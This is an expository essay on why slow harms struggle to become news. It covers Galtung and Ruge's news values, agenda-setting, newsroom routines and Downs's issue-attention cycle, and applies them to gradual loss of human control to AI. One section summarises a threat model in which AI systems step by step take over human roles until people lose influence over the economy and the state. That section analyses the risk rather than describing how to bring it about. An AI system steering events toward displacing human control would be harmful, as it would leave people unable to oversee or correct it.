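# Why slow harms struggle to become news: news values, the issue-attention cycle, and gradual loss of human control to AI

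## Slow harms, news and public attention: the basic ideas

Journalists report only a small part of what happens, and researchers have long tried to work out which events they choose and why. One early answer concerned how long events take. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge of the Peace Research Institute in Oslo observed that the building of a dam goes unnoticed but its inauguration does not. A dam takes years to build, and on most days a reporter at the site would find little new. The inauguration takes an afternoon, and a reporter can tell the whole story in the next morning's edition. The dam was an illustration; the articles Galtung and Ruge analysed dealt with crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus.

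Galtung and Ruge's theory also suggests that daily papers will tend to miss the erosion of a hillside over thirty years, even if it ruins more land than a landslide, because it doesn't happen on a particular date. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American scholar Anthony Downs argued that after a problem becomes news, public interest rises quickly and then fades, often while the problem remains. Together, the two theories give reason to expect that societies will be bad at noticing slow damage and at staying interested in it. This matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers think people could lose control of their societies to AI systems in small steps, with no single event to report.

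### What makes a harm slow

A slow harm is damage that builds up over years through many small changes, with no single moment at which it happens. The idea draws heavily on *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (Nixon, 2011), in which the literary scholar Rob Nixon used the term "slow violence" for "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". His examples include deforestation, acidifying oceans, drifting toxins and the radioactive aftermath of wars. He contrasted them with the usual picture of violence, which he thought newsworthy because it is "event focused, time bound, and body bound".

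Nixon's definition of slow violence includes being "out of sight" as well as being slow, which makes it hard to use for testing whether slowness reduces news coverage. If harm has to be out of sight to count, then slow violence gets little coverage by definition. The victims he describes are also mostly poor people who live far from the large Western newsrooms, and Galtung and Ruge expected journalists to pass over culturally distant places more easily, whatever happened there. For example, the United States exploded sixty-seven nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands in the 1940s and 1950s, and Nixon writes that women there were still giving birth to babies with fatal deformities in the 1980s. That harm was slow, but it also fell on a small population far from most American readers, so its neglect does not show how much slowness mattered.

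"Slow" here refers only to time. A slow harm need not be small, distant or secret. If a river loses its fish over forty years while a public agency publishes the count every spring, the harm is slow and anyone can look it up. Distant or secret harms can be sudden, such as an earthquake in a remote province or a chemical spill that a company conceals. Nixon points out that slow violence often grows exponentially, so a slow harm need not be steady.

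One disaster can also cause both sudden and slow harm. HVL's *Rob Nixon*, a Norwegian university's summary of the book, gives the example of Bhopal in India, where toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide factory in 1984. The leak killed thousands of people, and the pollution will keep affecting residents for decades. A newspaper could cover the leak thoroughly and still miss much of the damage.

### Coverage, attention, concern and policy

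Someone who complains that "nobody is paying attention" to a problem may mean any of four things, and they do not always move together.

Coverage is how much the news media report on a problem, and how prominently. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, the communication researcher Maxwell McCombs calls the pattern of coverage over a week, a month or a year the media agenda. A few issues get heavy emphasis and many get no mention at all. Nobody has to plan this pattern, which results from countless daily decisions by different journalists. The pattern a researcher finds also depends on which outlets are counted. Galtung and Ruge thought that weeklies, quarterlies and yearbooks partly cover the trends that daily papers miss, so counting only dailies will probably overstate how much the news media neglect those trends.

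Attention is how much the public has a problem in mind. It is usually measured with a question from the polling firm Gallup, which asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list. Respondents can give more than one answer, but few give many. In September 2026, the shares in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table added up to 133%. Problems therefore compete for the few answers each person gives.

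Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a particular problem. Problems hardly compete with each other on this measure, because a respondent can call every item on a list a very big problem. Results from April 2026 show how far apart the two measures can be. The first column of figures comes from Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026), and the second from Gallup's open question in the same month.

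| Problem | Called it a very big problem when asked | Named it without prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of health care | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Violent crime | 47% | 2% |
| Climate change | 39% | 1% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |

The categories do not match exactly. Gallup's figure for immigration covers immigration of any kind, for example, and its figure for climate change also covers the environment and pollution. Still, Americans were about equally concerned about climate change and illegal immigration, but roughly eleven times as many named immigration as climate change when they had to come up with a problem themselves. The slowness of climate change may widen the gap between concern and attention, but slowness cannot be the only cause, because violent crime also scored high on concern and very low on attention,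 even though crimes are sudden and usually have a culprit.

The policy agenda is the set of problems that a government is working on through laws, budgets or new agencies. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared public interest in various issues with changes in the organisation of the US government. Organisational activity peaked either during the period of greatest public interest or just after it. Government action therefore seems to be tied to attention, sometimes with a delay, but the timing does not prove that one caused the other, and a new agency may not reduce the problem. Concern without urgency may lead to much less action. Nixon complains that politicians and many voters treat environmental action as critical yet not urgent, partly because the benefits arrive long after the next election.

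### From coverage to attention: agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the claim that the more emphasis the media give an issue, the more important people will think it is. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw (1972), *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the day. They compared the answers with the previous month's news in the papers, magazines and television broadcasts available to those voters, and the two rankings of issues matched closely.

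In a later overview, McCombs counted more than 300 published studies. Researchers usually rank the issues twice, once by coverage and once by how important the public considers them, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. A value of +1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Most comparisons give +0.5 or more, and one study of the entire 1960s gave +0.78.

A match like this could arise without media influence if editors and voters were both reacting to the same war or rise in prices. McCombs answers that the evidence also includes laboratory experiments and studies that followed the same people over time. He accepts that the effect has limits, and his main example is the scandal over President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. The affair received enormous coverage, but most Americans did not think it was relevant to how well Clinton was governing.

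Relevance matters in less dramatic cases too. The correlation between newspapers' priorities and people's own was +0.68 among those who found an election both important and confusing, but only +0.29 among those who felt little need to learn about it because it seemed unimportant to them. This could be a further handicap for slow harms, since even regular coverage of a gradual change may have little effect on readers' priorities if they do not see what it has to do with them.

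Agenda-setting is a claim about attention only. It does not follow that heavy coverage makes people more worried, or that a government will act.

### The claim in two parts

The claim under examination combines the two theories:

1. News values determine which problems gain public attention. A news value is a feature of an event or story that makes journalists more likely to select it, such as suddenness or a named culprit, and Galtung and Ruge listed twelve of them.
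2. The issue-attention cycle determines how long a problem keeps that attention. This is Downs's account, in five stages, of how public interest in a problem rises and then declines.

The first part assumes, without stating it, that news coverage influences what the public thinks about, an effect called agenda-setting. News values only affect the coverage itself. If agenda-setting were weak, newspapers could be badly skewed towards sudden events without much changing the public's priorities, because people have other sources of information. Shoppers notice rising prices without reading about them, for example, though nobody notices the acidity of an ocean through daily experience.

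The second part does not by itself distinguish slow harms from sudden disasters, because public interest in both fades. But by the time the public has lost interest in a flood, the water has usually gone down, whereas a slow harm is likely to be still growing when interest fades.

One of the two parts could be wrong even if the other is right. Evidence that slow and sudden harms of similar size get similar coverage would count against the first. The second would be in doubt if problems, once noticed, tended to hold the public's attention for as long as they lasted. Journalists may well discover slow harms late but then cover them for decades, which would call for a quite different remedy from the one for a public that keeps forgetting.

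### Gradual loss of human control

Gradual loss of human control means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over people's roles in them step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work, and that this dependence would shrink as AI did more of it. Their example is a cup of coffee, which someone in a rich country can reliably buy because farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it and because the buyer earns money from a job. If AI systems did most of the work, including the buyer's, fewer people would have wages to spend and businesses would have less reason to supply what people want.

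The gradual loss of human control to AI is a prediction, and whether it is correct is a separate question from whether journalists would report it if it came true. It has the form of a slow harm because each step, such as a firm leaving hiring to software, would be small and might look like an ordinary business decision.

Many people in the United States already worry about AI, so a lack of worry does not seem to be the obstacle there. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from late September, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that the numbers varied with the wording of the question, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing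 Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before.

Concern about AI does not mean that people give it much attention. In September 2026 only 1% of Americans gave Gallup an answer that it filed under "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. Some people who fear for their jobs may have said "unemployment" instead, but that category was also at 1%. Part of the gap comes from the form of the question, as it does for crime or health care. People who tell a pollster that they fear for human survival may be picturing a sudden catastrophe, so the 73% is a poor guide to how many have ever thought about a gradual loss of control.

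### What the evidence can establish

Researchers have studied the two-part claim in several ways. Some compare coverage with measured harm, such as the number of articles about each cause of death with the number of deaths. This can show that coverage is out of proportion to harm, but not that slowness is the reason, since slow and sudden harms differ in many other ways. Experiments that show people different versions of a story are better at isolating a cause. However, researchers can't learn much from a reader's reaction in one sitting about what editors choose or how long an effect lasts. Records of attention over decades can show whether attention rises and falls as Downs described, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because so many things change in the same years. Case histories can trace how a particular slow harm finally became news, although historians mostly write about the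 harms that did. Counts of AI stories can show what journalists have preferred to report about AI so far, but there is not yet an agreed measure of lost human control to compare them with.

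## How events become news: the theory of selection

Bednarek and Caple (2017), in *Delving into the Discourse*, trace the idea of newsworthiness to Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 described some conventions for choosing news items. But almost everybody cites Galtung and Ruge's 1965 paper, which contains the usual argument for why newspapers neglect slow change. Most of that argument is reasoning from first principles. Galtung and Ruge did collect data, but none that could test the argument.

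### The radio dial

Galtung and Ruge compared the world to an enormous set of radio stations that broadcast all the time, because something is always happening to everyone. Even sleep is something happening, they noted, but culture determines what people count as an event. A listener who spins the dial quickly hears only a jumble. To make sense of anything, he has to stay on one station for a while and miss the others. Journalists have to choose in the same way, and the theory is about which signals they choose.

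They drew eight factors from this picture and expected them to work in much the same way in any culture. They then added four more that they thought mattered at least in the north-western part of the world.

| Factor | An event is more likely to become news if |
|---|---|
| 1. Frequency | it unfolds in about the time between two editions |
| 2. Threshold | it is large, or has grown sharply |
| 3. Unambiguity | it has one clear meaning |
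| 4. Meaningfulness | it happens in a familiar culture, or matters to the audience |
| 5. Consonance | it fits what journalists expect or want |
| 6. Unexpectedness | it is rare or hard to predict |
| 7. Continuity | the subject is already in the news |
| 8. Composition | it balances the other items on the page or in the bulletin |
| 9. Elite nations | it involves a powerful country |
| 10. Elite people | it involves powerful or famous people |
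| 11. Reference to persons | it looks like the doing of particular individuals |
| 12. Negativity | its consequences are bad |

In this theory, an event can be both consonant and unexpected, because journalists pick surprises from among the things they already half expect. A military coup in Latin America, one of the paper's examples, could qualify on both counts because nobody knew the date in advance, but it fitted what foreign editors believed about the region.

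### What counts against slow harms

Galtung and Ruge used "frequency" to mean the time an event needs to "unfold itself and acquire meaning", not how often it happens. They claimed that a news outlet is most likely to report events whose time-span resembles its own publishing interval. An event can therefore be too quick for a newspaper as well as too slow. A daily will report a single murder, but if someone dies every minute in a battle, it will report the battle rather than each death. They suggested that a newspaper published every minute might report on the individual soldier.

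Whether an event unfolds at the right pace to become news depends on how often a particular outlet publishes. Galtung and Ruge therefore thought that the weekly reviews in some newspapers could, like weeklies and yearbooks, catch some of the trends that daily news misses. The same reasoning suggests that websites that update all day should be worse at covering slow change than the dailies of 1965 were, but this is a guess, since a website can also keep a long investigation on display for a month.

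Threshold covers both how big an event is and how much it has grown. The second part draws on the just noticeable difference, a term from the psychology of perception for the smallest change a person can detect. That difference gets larger as the starting level rises, so the more dramatic the news already is, the more drama must be added for anyone to notice a change.

A threshold for growth could keep a slow harm out of the news. Suppose, for example, that editors run a story about a harm only if it has grown by at least 5% since the year before. A harm that grows by 3% a year never qualifies, but after 24 years it has compounded to 1.03²⁴, or about 2.03, times its original size. Another harm that starts at the same size jumps by 6% in one year and then stops growing. It gets a story, though after 24 years it is only about half as big as the unreported harm.

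This result depends on editors comparing each year with the last. If they compared each year with ten years earlier, they would see a 34% rise in the slow harm every time. The obstacle in this example is the editors' habit of comparing consecutive years, which they could change even if the harm kept growing at the same rate.

An event can be unambiguous without being simple. A plane crash may have complicated causes, but everyone agrees that it is a crash and that it is bad. Galtung and Ruge thought that publishers might fear losing sales over ambiguous stories, and that a story with several inconsistent implications gives little help to readers who want to act on the news. Slow harms are often ambiguous. If a river is losing its fish, the cause may be a dam, the farms upstream or warmer water, and each explanation makes a different story with different people to blame. An editor may wait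 until somebody settles the question.

Reference to persons is the factor they found most in need of explanation. News tends to take the form of a sentence whose subject is a named person or small group, with the event as the result of what they did. The alternative is to present the event as the outcome of social forces, or "structures". They offered five reasons why reporters find people easier:

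- Western culture treats people as masters of their own destiny.
- Readers can identify with a person, or against one.
- A person can act between two editions, whereas a structure is hard to pin down in time and space.
- The attention that journalists pay to elites already brings individuals into the news.
- One interview is enough for a story about a person, but a story about a structure takes many interviews, observation and data. It is also easier to photograph a person (they thought structures might be better suited to film, "perhaps").

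They did not choose between these explanations, and suspected that the explanations reinforce one another. However, the explanations imply different remedies. Spending more money could help a news organisation overcome the problem described in the last one, but would do little to change a culture's belief in free will.

Galtung (2019) was still making the complaint more than half a century later in *Anti Reuter*. He reproduced an 1883 memorandum in which the head of the Reuter news agency asked his correspondents for fires, explosions, floods, shipwrecks, riots and sensational murders. Galtung objected that the list covered only action and left out the structures that generate it. Students still learn a similar preference. *Essential elements of the news genre*, a MediaSmarts teaching page, describes single events as more newsworthy than ongoing ones, and specific people as more newsworthy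 than groups or systems.

Slow harms are bad news, but Galtung and Ruge's reasons why the news favors negative events mostly apply to sudden ones. Destruction is usually faster than construction. An accident can kill in a moment a person who took years to raise. People also agree more readily that a bad event is bad than that a good one is good. Bad news suits an anxious audience. Where people take progress for granted, bad events are also rarer and harder to predict.

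For journalists, a slow harm has much in common with good news. It is often as gradual as progress is. People may dispute whether it is happening, and once they accept that it is, nobody is surprised when it continues. The paper remarks that when an important person is sick, the press over-reports the slightest improvement compared with a steady decline. If this holds more widely, a harm that everyone expects to get worse may make news mainly when it briefly gets better.

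### The chain from event to reader

Journalists select an event and then accentuate whatever made it newsworthy. Galtung and Ruge called these steps selection and distortion. Everyone who handles the item afterwards selects and distorts again, which Galtung and Ruge called replication. At the time, a foreign story might pass from a reporter through several bureaus of a news agency to an editor and then to the person who laid out the page, a chain of seven or eight steps. A newspaper with its own correspondent could cut the chain to two. The reader then selects again by skimming.

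Repeated selection can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has to pass through seven links, each of which passes on a dramatic story with probability 0.95 and an undramatic one with probability 0.70. The dramatic story survives the whole chain about 70% of the time (0.95⁷) and the undramatic one about 8% (0.70⁷). Nobody in this chain is very biased, yet the dramatic story gets through more than eight times as often. With only two links, the figures would be 90% and 49%, which suggests that a paper with its own correspondents, and so a shorter chain, should lose fewer undramatic stories.

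The calculation assumes that each link decides independently, which is probably not true in practice. Galtung and Ruge expected each link at a mass-circulation paper to anticipate what the next one wants. An editor would then have little reason to reject stories, because he would mostly see ones that others had already tailored to his taste. Most losses would happen early in the chain, when a reporter decides not to pursue a story.

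Distortion is a separate problem, because slow harms that do get reported may no longer look slow. A reporter writing about a river's forty-year decline is likely to begin with the morning dead fish floated to the surface.

### Adding up the factors

To work out how the factors combine, Galtung and Ruge simplified by treating each factor as either present or absent in an event. An event's score is the number of factors it has, from 0 to 12. Galtung and Ruge proposed three hypotheses about these scores.

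The additivity hypothesis is that the higher an event's score, the more likely it is to become news. The complementarity hypothesis is that an event low on one factor must be high on another to become news. An earthquake, for example, has no culprit but makes the news because it is so destructive. The twelve factors form 66 possible pairs, so this hypothesis has 66 versions. According to the exclusion hypothesis, an event that is low on both factors in a pair does not become news.

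They imagined that an event needs 6 points out of 12 to be accepted. There are 924 ways to choose six factors from twelve, so two stories on the same page can both score exactly 6 without sharing a single factor. They thought this variety explained why the public doesn't notice the factors at work.

Some of the pairs are directly relevant to slow change. One version of complementarity is that the more culturally distant a country is, the more its events need to satisfy the frequency condition. The press would then miss the build-up of small changes there and report only the coup or the famine at the end. Readers would come to see distant countries as places where things happen suddenly.

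Suppose a fire kills thirty workers one night in a factory in a large American city, and air pollution shortens lives in the same city over thirty years. The scores below for these two harms are judgements made to show how the method works.

| Factor | Fatal factory fire | Long-term air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (over by the next edition) | 0 (takes decades) |
| Threshold | 1 (thirty deaths at once) | 0 (large total, tiny daily change) |
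| Unambiguity | 1 (the deaths have an obvious cause) | 0 (hard to tie any one death to the air) |
| Meaningfulness | 1 (local readers) | 1 (local readers) |
| Consonance | 1 (a familiar kind of disaster) | 1 (a familiar kind of problem) |
| Unexpectedness | 1 (nobody saw it coming) | 0 (the air was also bad yesterday) |
| Continuity | 0 (not yet in the news) | 0 (not yet in the news) |
| Composition | 0 (no help from the day's other news) | 0 (no help from the day's other news) |
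| Elite nations | 1 (United States) | 1 (United States) |
| Elite people | 0 (factory workers) | 0 (ordinary residents) |
| Reference to persons | 1 (named victims, an owner to question) | 0 (countless drivers and chimneys) |
| Negativity | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 4 |

If an event needs 6 points to become news, the fire easily qualifies and the pollution does not. The number of deaths from pollution hardly affects this result, because even a hundred times as many deaths as the fire caused could add at most one point, for threshold.

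Complementarity also explains how the pollution could become news. Suppose the head of the city's health department resigns and accuses the mayor of hiding the readings. The story now has the right frequency, is unexpected, and involves the actions of powerful people, so it scores at least 8. But most of the coverage would probably be about the resignation and the mayor.

The totals are less exact than they look, because nobody has shown that the twelve factors deserve equal weight and because the factors overlap. Galtung and Ruge themselves say that reporters prefer people to structures, and bad news to good, partly because people and bad news fit the frequency condition. A slow harm can therefore lose points on several factors because it fails that one condition.

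### What the 1965 data could test

Galtung and Ruge coded 1,262 cuttings from four Oslo newspapers: 423 about the Congo and 174 about Cuba, both from around July 1960, and 665 about Cyprus from March and early April 1964. They used the cuttings to test four hypotheses, all based on complementarity. One was that the lower a person's rank, the more negative an event has to be to make the news. They compared top leaders, other elites and ordinary people in nine national groups, and 23 of 27 comparisons fit this hypothesis, although the comparisons overlapped. The data neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted the idea that events in more distant countries have to be more negative to make the news.

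None of the four hypotheses was about frequency. The sample could not have tested the role of frequency in coverage of slow developments, because all three subjects were crises. Only the Cyprus crisis had clearly built up over a long time. Galtung and Ruge explain in a footnote that they chose a few weeks around the arrival of the United Nations, for comparison with the Congo, and so left out the earlier build-up.

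They also looked only at what newspapers had printed, so they could not see what editors had rejected. According to *50 years of Galtung and Ruge* (Joye, Heinrich and Wöhlert, 2016), Karl Erik Rosengren objected in the 1970s that nobody can identify a distortion without independent information about what happened. Another critic, Stig Hjarvard, pointed out that elites might dominate the news because they actually play a larger part in events. Galtung and Ruge knew much of this. They wrote that the proper test would be to watch journalists at work, and that their article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates" the presence of the factors. Joye and colleagues argue that later writers forgot these warnings as the article became a classic.

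One of Joye's own studies did use independent information, comparing disaster coverage in four Belgian newspapers between 1986 and 2006 with an international disaster database. It found large gaps in which disasters the papers covered. It also found that articles concentrated on the dramatic event and paid little attention to causes and aftermath. Joye and colleagues connect this focus on the event with the frequency factor, and it is better evidence for that factor than anything in the 1965 paper. But the study was limited to disasters, so it cannot show how editors treat a harm that never reaches a crisis.

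### The factors in British newspapers

Harcup and O'Neill (2001), both former journalists, started from published stories rather than from theory. For *What Is News?*, they read 1,276 lead stories from the March 1999 news pages of the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph*, and looked for the twelve factors in each.

Unambiguity and elite people were the most common news factors, each appearing in about 46% of the stories. Frequency appeared in 37%, reference to something negative in 36%, and reference to persons in 33%. Threshold appeared in only 14%, which surprised the researchers. The elite people were often soap stars and footballers rather than the powerful figures Galtung and Ruge had in mind.

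Frequency turned up in only 37% of lead stories, far fewer than expected if it were a strong filter. Harcup and O'Neill found reports of trends and speculation, and others with no clear timescale. But the rest of the news was not necessarily about slow change. Much of it was entertainment, including a *Daily Mail* story about David Beckham's haircut.

Harcup and O'Neill's counts average about 3.1 factors per story, far below the 6 that Galtung and Ruge used as an example. If the threshold were 3, the air pollution in the table above would qualify with a score of 4. But Harcup and O'Neill seem to have scored more strictly than the table does. They found cultural proximity in only 220 stories and explained this by the lack of foreign news, so domestic stories evidently earned few points for being close to home. Without its points for meaningfulness and elite nations, the pollution would score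 2 and the fire 7. The fire ranks higher under either scoring, but the method does not establish how many points a story needs to become news.

Harcup and O'Neill questioned almost every factor. On threshold, they asked whether twenty deaths in ten road accidents counted as bigger than five deaths in one rail crash. They doubted that frequency and unambiguity were properties of events at all, because journalists are good at picking a small event out of a longer process and learn to write a clear opening to an unclear story. Newspapers reported NATO's bombing of Serbia unambiguously, for example, although the bombing itself was far from unambiguous. Harcup and O'Neill therefore left both factors out of their own list of ten news values: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-ups and the newspaper's own agenda.

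This makes the outlook for slow harms better than the 1965 theory implies. If a skilled reporter can nearly always find a suitable event inside a slow process, slowness only makes the story harder to write. But the reporter must still want to write it, and a survey of published stories cannot show how often reporters decide a story isn't worth the trouble.

In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) tested their own list of news values on 711 lead stories that ten British newspapers published in November 2014. They found bad news in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49% and entertainment in 47%. Magnitude, which covers the number of people affected and the potential impact, appeared in only 23%. They then expanded the list to fifteen values by adding exclusivity, conflict, drama, audio-visuals and shareability. A story is shareable if journalists think people will pass it on through social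 media. The researchers found shareability hard to define, but they quote an editor who described the most shared stories as "stuff that makes you laugh and stuff that makes you angry".

Conflict, drama and shareability probably favour sudden events, but exclusivity and audio-visuals could help a slow harm. A newspaper's own investigation or survey can produce an exclusive, so the newspaper can create the event it needs. One of the most shared stories on Twitter in 2014 was a *Telegraph* infographic showing how many Palestinian children Israeli forces had killed over a period of time, though it had no conventional new angle. A chart of this kind shows years of change in one picture, which avoids the problem of comparing each year only with the last.

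In his *Preface* to a book about the media, some fifty years after the original paper, Galtung describes concentrating on four factors: high-status people, high-status countries, actors as opposed to structures, and something negative. The argument that slow harms struggle to become news therefore relies heavily on frequency, a factor that Galtung and Ruge never tested, that Harcup and O'Neill dropped, and that Galtung himself left out of this shorter list. A preference for stories about people has better support, although Harcup and O'Neill found many stories that revolved around organisations instead.

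### Newsroom routines

A rival explanation focuses on how journalists work. On this view, organisations produce news with limited staff and fixed deadlines, and what they leave out depends more on their schedules and sources than on any property of events.

*Making News by Doing Work* (Tuchman, 1973) draws on more than two years of observation at a television station and a daily newspaper in the same city. The journalists there sorted stories into hard news, such as a fire or a bill before the legislature, and soft news, such as a bus driver who wished every passenger good morning. They divided hard news into spot, developing and continuing news. They told Tuchman that these labels described subject matter, but they could not define them consistently. The television station sometimes ran a story as soft news when its main competitor ran it as hard news.

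Tuchman concluded that the labels described the work a story involved: whether anyone could schedule it, how urgent it was, and how many people it would need. When Martin Luther King was shot, the newspaper treated the story as developing news and had to reset its front page three times. The local television station treated it as spot news and had less work than usual, because the national network took over the start of the late bulletin. The two newsrooms classified the same event differently because they used different technology.

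She also divided stories by who controls their timing. Prescheduled events, such as debates and trials, have an announced date. Unscheduled events, such as fires, happen without warning. Nonscheduled stories appear whenever the newsroom decides to run them, and in hard news they are mostly investigations. *The New York Times*, for example, held the Pentagon Papers, which were secret government documents, for three months before publishing extracts.

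Many slow harms would be nonscheduled stories, which an editor can run on any day of the year and can therefore easily put off. Reporters have their own reasons to delay them. Tuchman found that reporters always had more stories than they could cover, and that skimming several was a surer way to produce copy than digging into one, because the digging might lead nowhere or the news desk might dismiss the result.

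Long-running stories are not necessarily a problem for newsrooms. The journalists' standard example of continuing news was a legislative bill, which can take months to pass. They liked such stories because they knew the procedure and could plan around it, which left staff free to cover unexpected events such as fires. A slow harm should therefore get more regular coverage if it comes with scheduled hearings, court dates or official reports. Galtung and Ruge could reply that each hearing is an event of the right frequency, so the two theories are hard to tell apart on this point.

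If a newspaper dismisses its environment reporter, a theory based on newsroom routines gives a reason to expect less coverage of harm to a river, but a theory based only on properties of events does not, because the harm is as slow and ambiguous as before. Bell's 1991 book *The Language of News Media*, as Harcup and O'Neill summarise it, combines the two approaches by keeping the twelve factors and adding four that concern the production of news: competition for scoops, the chance to attach a story to a bigger one already running, advance scheduling, and ready-made text such as press releases.

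The sociologists Molotch and Lester compared the mass media to a clinic's patient records, which can be poor for "good organizational reasons". Such records are an unreliable guide to the patients, but a researcher can learn a lot from them about how the clinic works. Molotch and Lester wanted to study news in the same way, to learn how powerful people come to determine what the public experiences. On that view, a slow harm could stay out of the news mainly because no one with regular access to reporters wants to promote it, rather than because it is slow.

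Tuchman's study offers only limited evidence about neglected stories. It shows how newsrooms handle the stories they accept. She says in a footnote that she set aside how journalists decide which events are newsworthy, and assumed that the events she discussed had already been judged newsworthy. It is reasonable to infer that the same routines keep slow harms out, but she did not measure this.

The two explanations lead to different advice. Galtung and Ruge urged journalists to counteract all twelve factors. They wanted more background and build-up, better training in reporting long-term developments, and follow-up stories even after a long break. They added that elite newspapers already tried to do much of this, but thought mainly elites read them. If Tuchman is right, training alone will not achieve much, because trained reporters return to a newsroom that still rewards skimming. It might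 help more to assign a reporter to the river permanently, or to persuade the agency that counts the fish to announce its report date in advance.

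## How public concern rises and fades: Downs's model and its rivals

News values may explain why a problem gets into the papers, but not what happens to it once people have read about it, which was the subject of Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology*. In the few years before 1972, Americans' interest in the environment had grown much faster than the environment had changed. Downs thought that public interest in most American domestic "crises" rose and then gave way to boredom, and that neither had much to do with whether conditions were improving. He argued from examples and, as Peters and Hogwood noted in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, based the model on his own perception without measuring public interest.

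### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but most people have not noticed it. Downs claimed that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested. His examples were racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. The history of pollution also suggests that public concern does not always match the severity of a problem. According to Dunlap, Lutzenhiser and Rosa in *Understanding Environmental Problems*, pollution sometimes reached severe levels without worrying many people. Later, public attention to air pollution varied considerably even when measured levels changed very little.

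Downs's claim that conditions have usually begun to improve by the time the public discovers a problem does not fit slow harms that keep accumulating. If a problem is already easing, people suffer during the delay, but the delay does not leave a bigger problem behind. A river that loses fish every year, however, is in its worst state yet when the public finds out. Late discovery of this kind of harm therefore does more damage than Downs's examples suggest.

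Downs called the second stage "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". The public suddenly becomes aware of the problem, perhaps because of dramatic events such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, or "for other reasons" that Downs left unspecified. People are alarmed but confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon. Downs attributed this confidence partly to public pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution. He also blamed a national habit of seeing obstacles to progress as external to the structure of society, which led people to believe that enough effort would remove them without any reorganisation of society itself. He thought older cultures were more pessimistic, so the second stage may look different outside the United States.

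In the third stage, the enthusiasm weakens as people gradually realise that a solution would take large sacrifices as well as money, because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit someone, often millions of people. One of Downs's examples was housing. He wrote that most upper-middle-class white Americans valued living apart from poor people and black people, so those groups could not get equal access to the suburbs unless the residents gave up that separation.

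Downs does not make clear whether he thought people learn the cost before or after the government acts. Peters and Hogwood thought the order mattered a lot. If people see the cost first, they may lose interest before the government has built anything. But often the costs only become apparent once a law has passed and officials try to carry it out, and by then there may be agencies and programmes that will not disappear just because interest has declined.

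The third stage blends into the fourth, in which interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and push the problem out of their minds, and others get bored. Most feel some mixture. Downs did not estimate how common each reaction was, which would be useful to know because they seem to call for different responses. News of a partial success might encourage people who had given up, but probably wouldn't interest the bored. A more frightening report could win back bored readers but drive the threatened ones further away. Meanwhile, some other problem is usually entering its own second stage, and it attracts more attention because it is newer.

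Downs described the last stage, the post-problem stage, as a "twilight realm" of lesser attention and occasional revivals. The problem may be largely unsolved, but it is better placed than one the public never noticed, because the burst of interest may have produced new institutions and policies. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government set up early in the War on Poverty, its anti-poverty campaign of the 1960s. In 1972 the Office still existed, and many of its programmes had done well on far less money than it would take to reduce poverty decisively. Another agency replaced it in 1975 and closed in 1981, but some of the Office's programmes, including the Head Start preschools, outlived both agencies.

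An old problem can also attract attention again as part of a new one. For these reasons, Downs expected problems that had been through the cycle to get more attention and effort, on average, than problems not yet discovered. Peters and Hogwood found a similar asymmetry in government. In five policy areas, organisational activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it, although they counted closing agencies as activity, as well as creating them.

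### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs was inconsistent about how many problems follow this course. He wrote at first of "most key domestic problems", and later that not all major social problems do. Those that do generally meet three conditions, at least to some degree:

1. A minority suffers much more than the majority. Downs's examples included unemployment, crime and poor public transport. Each affected millions of people, but usually less than 15% of the population.
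2. The arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority.
3. The problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or no longer has them. Public interest in the problems behind the city riots fell sharply once the riots stopped, or, as Downs added, once the media stopped reporting them so intensively.

Smog and congestion from cars show how the conditions work together. Everyone in a smoggy city breathes the same air, but people with weak lungs suffer more from it. Poor people without cars suffer in another way, because they depend on buses and trains. When Downs was writing, fuel-tax revenue could not be spent on public transport. This benefited car owners in the short run, as well as the automobile and highway lobbies, so the second condition holds. The third does too, because traffic jams look much the same from day to day.

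Smog might build up for years until a week of unusually bad air fills the hospitals and brings in reporters. Politicians promise to clean it up. People then learn that clean air would require many of those who demanded it to drive less. They still dislike smog, but they would rather not think about their part in it, and they soon have a newer problem to worry about.

Technology can interrupt this sequence. Downs accepted that a technical solution sometimes removes the harm and costs people only money, though he thought Americans were too quick to assume that one existed. Catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting in the mid-1970s, partly solved the smog problem by cleaning exhaust gases, so drivers could pollute less without driving less. Reducing congestion, however, still requires some people to leave their cars at home. The third stage may therefore be much milder for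 one problem than for another, even when both have the same cause.

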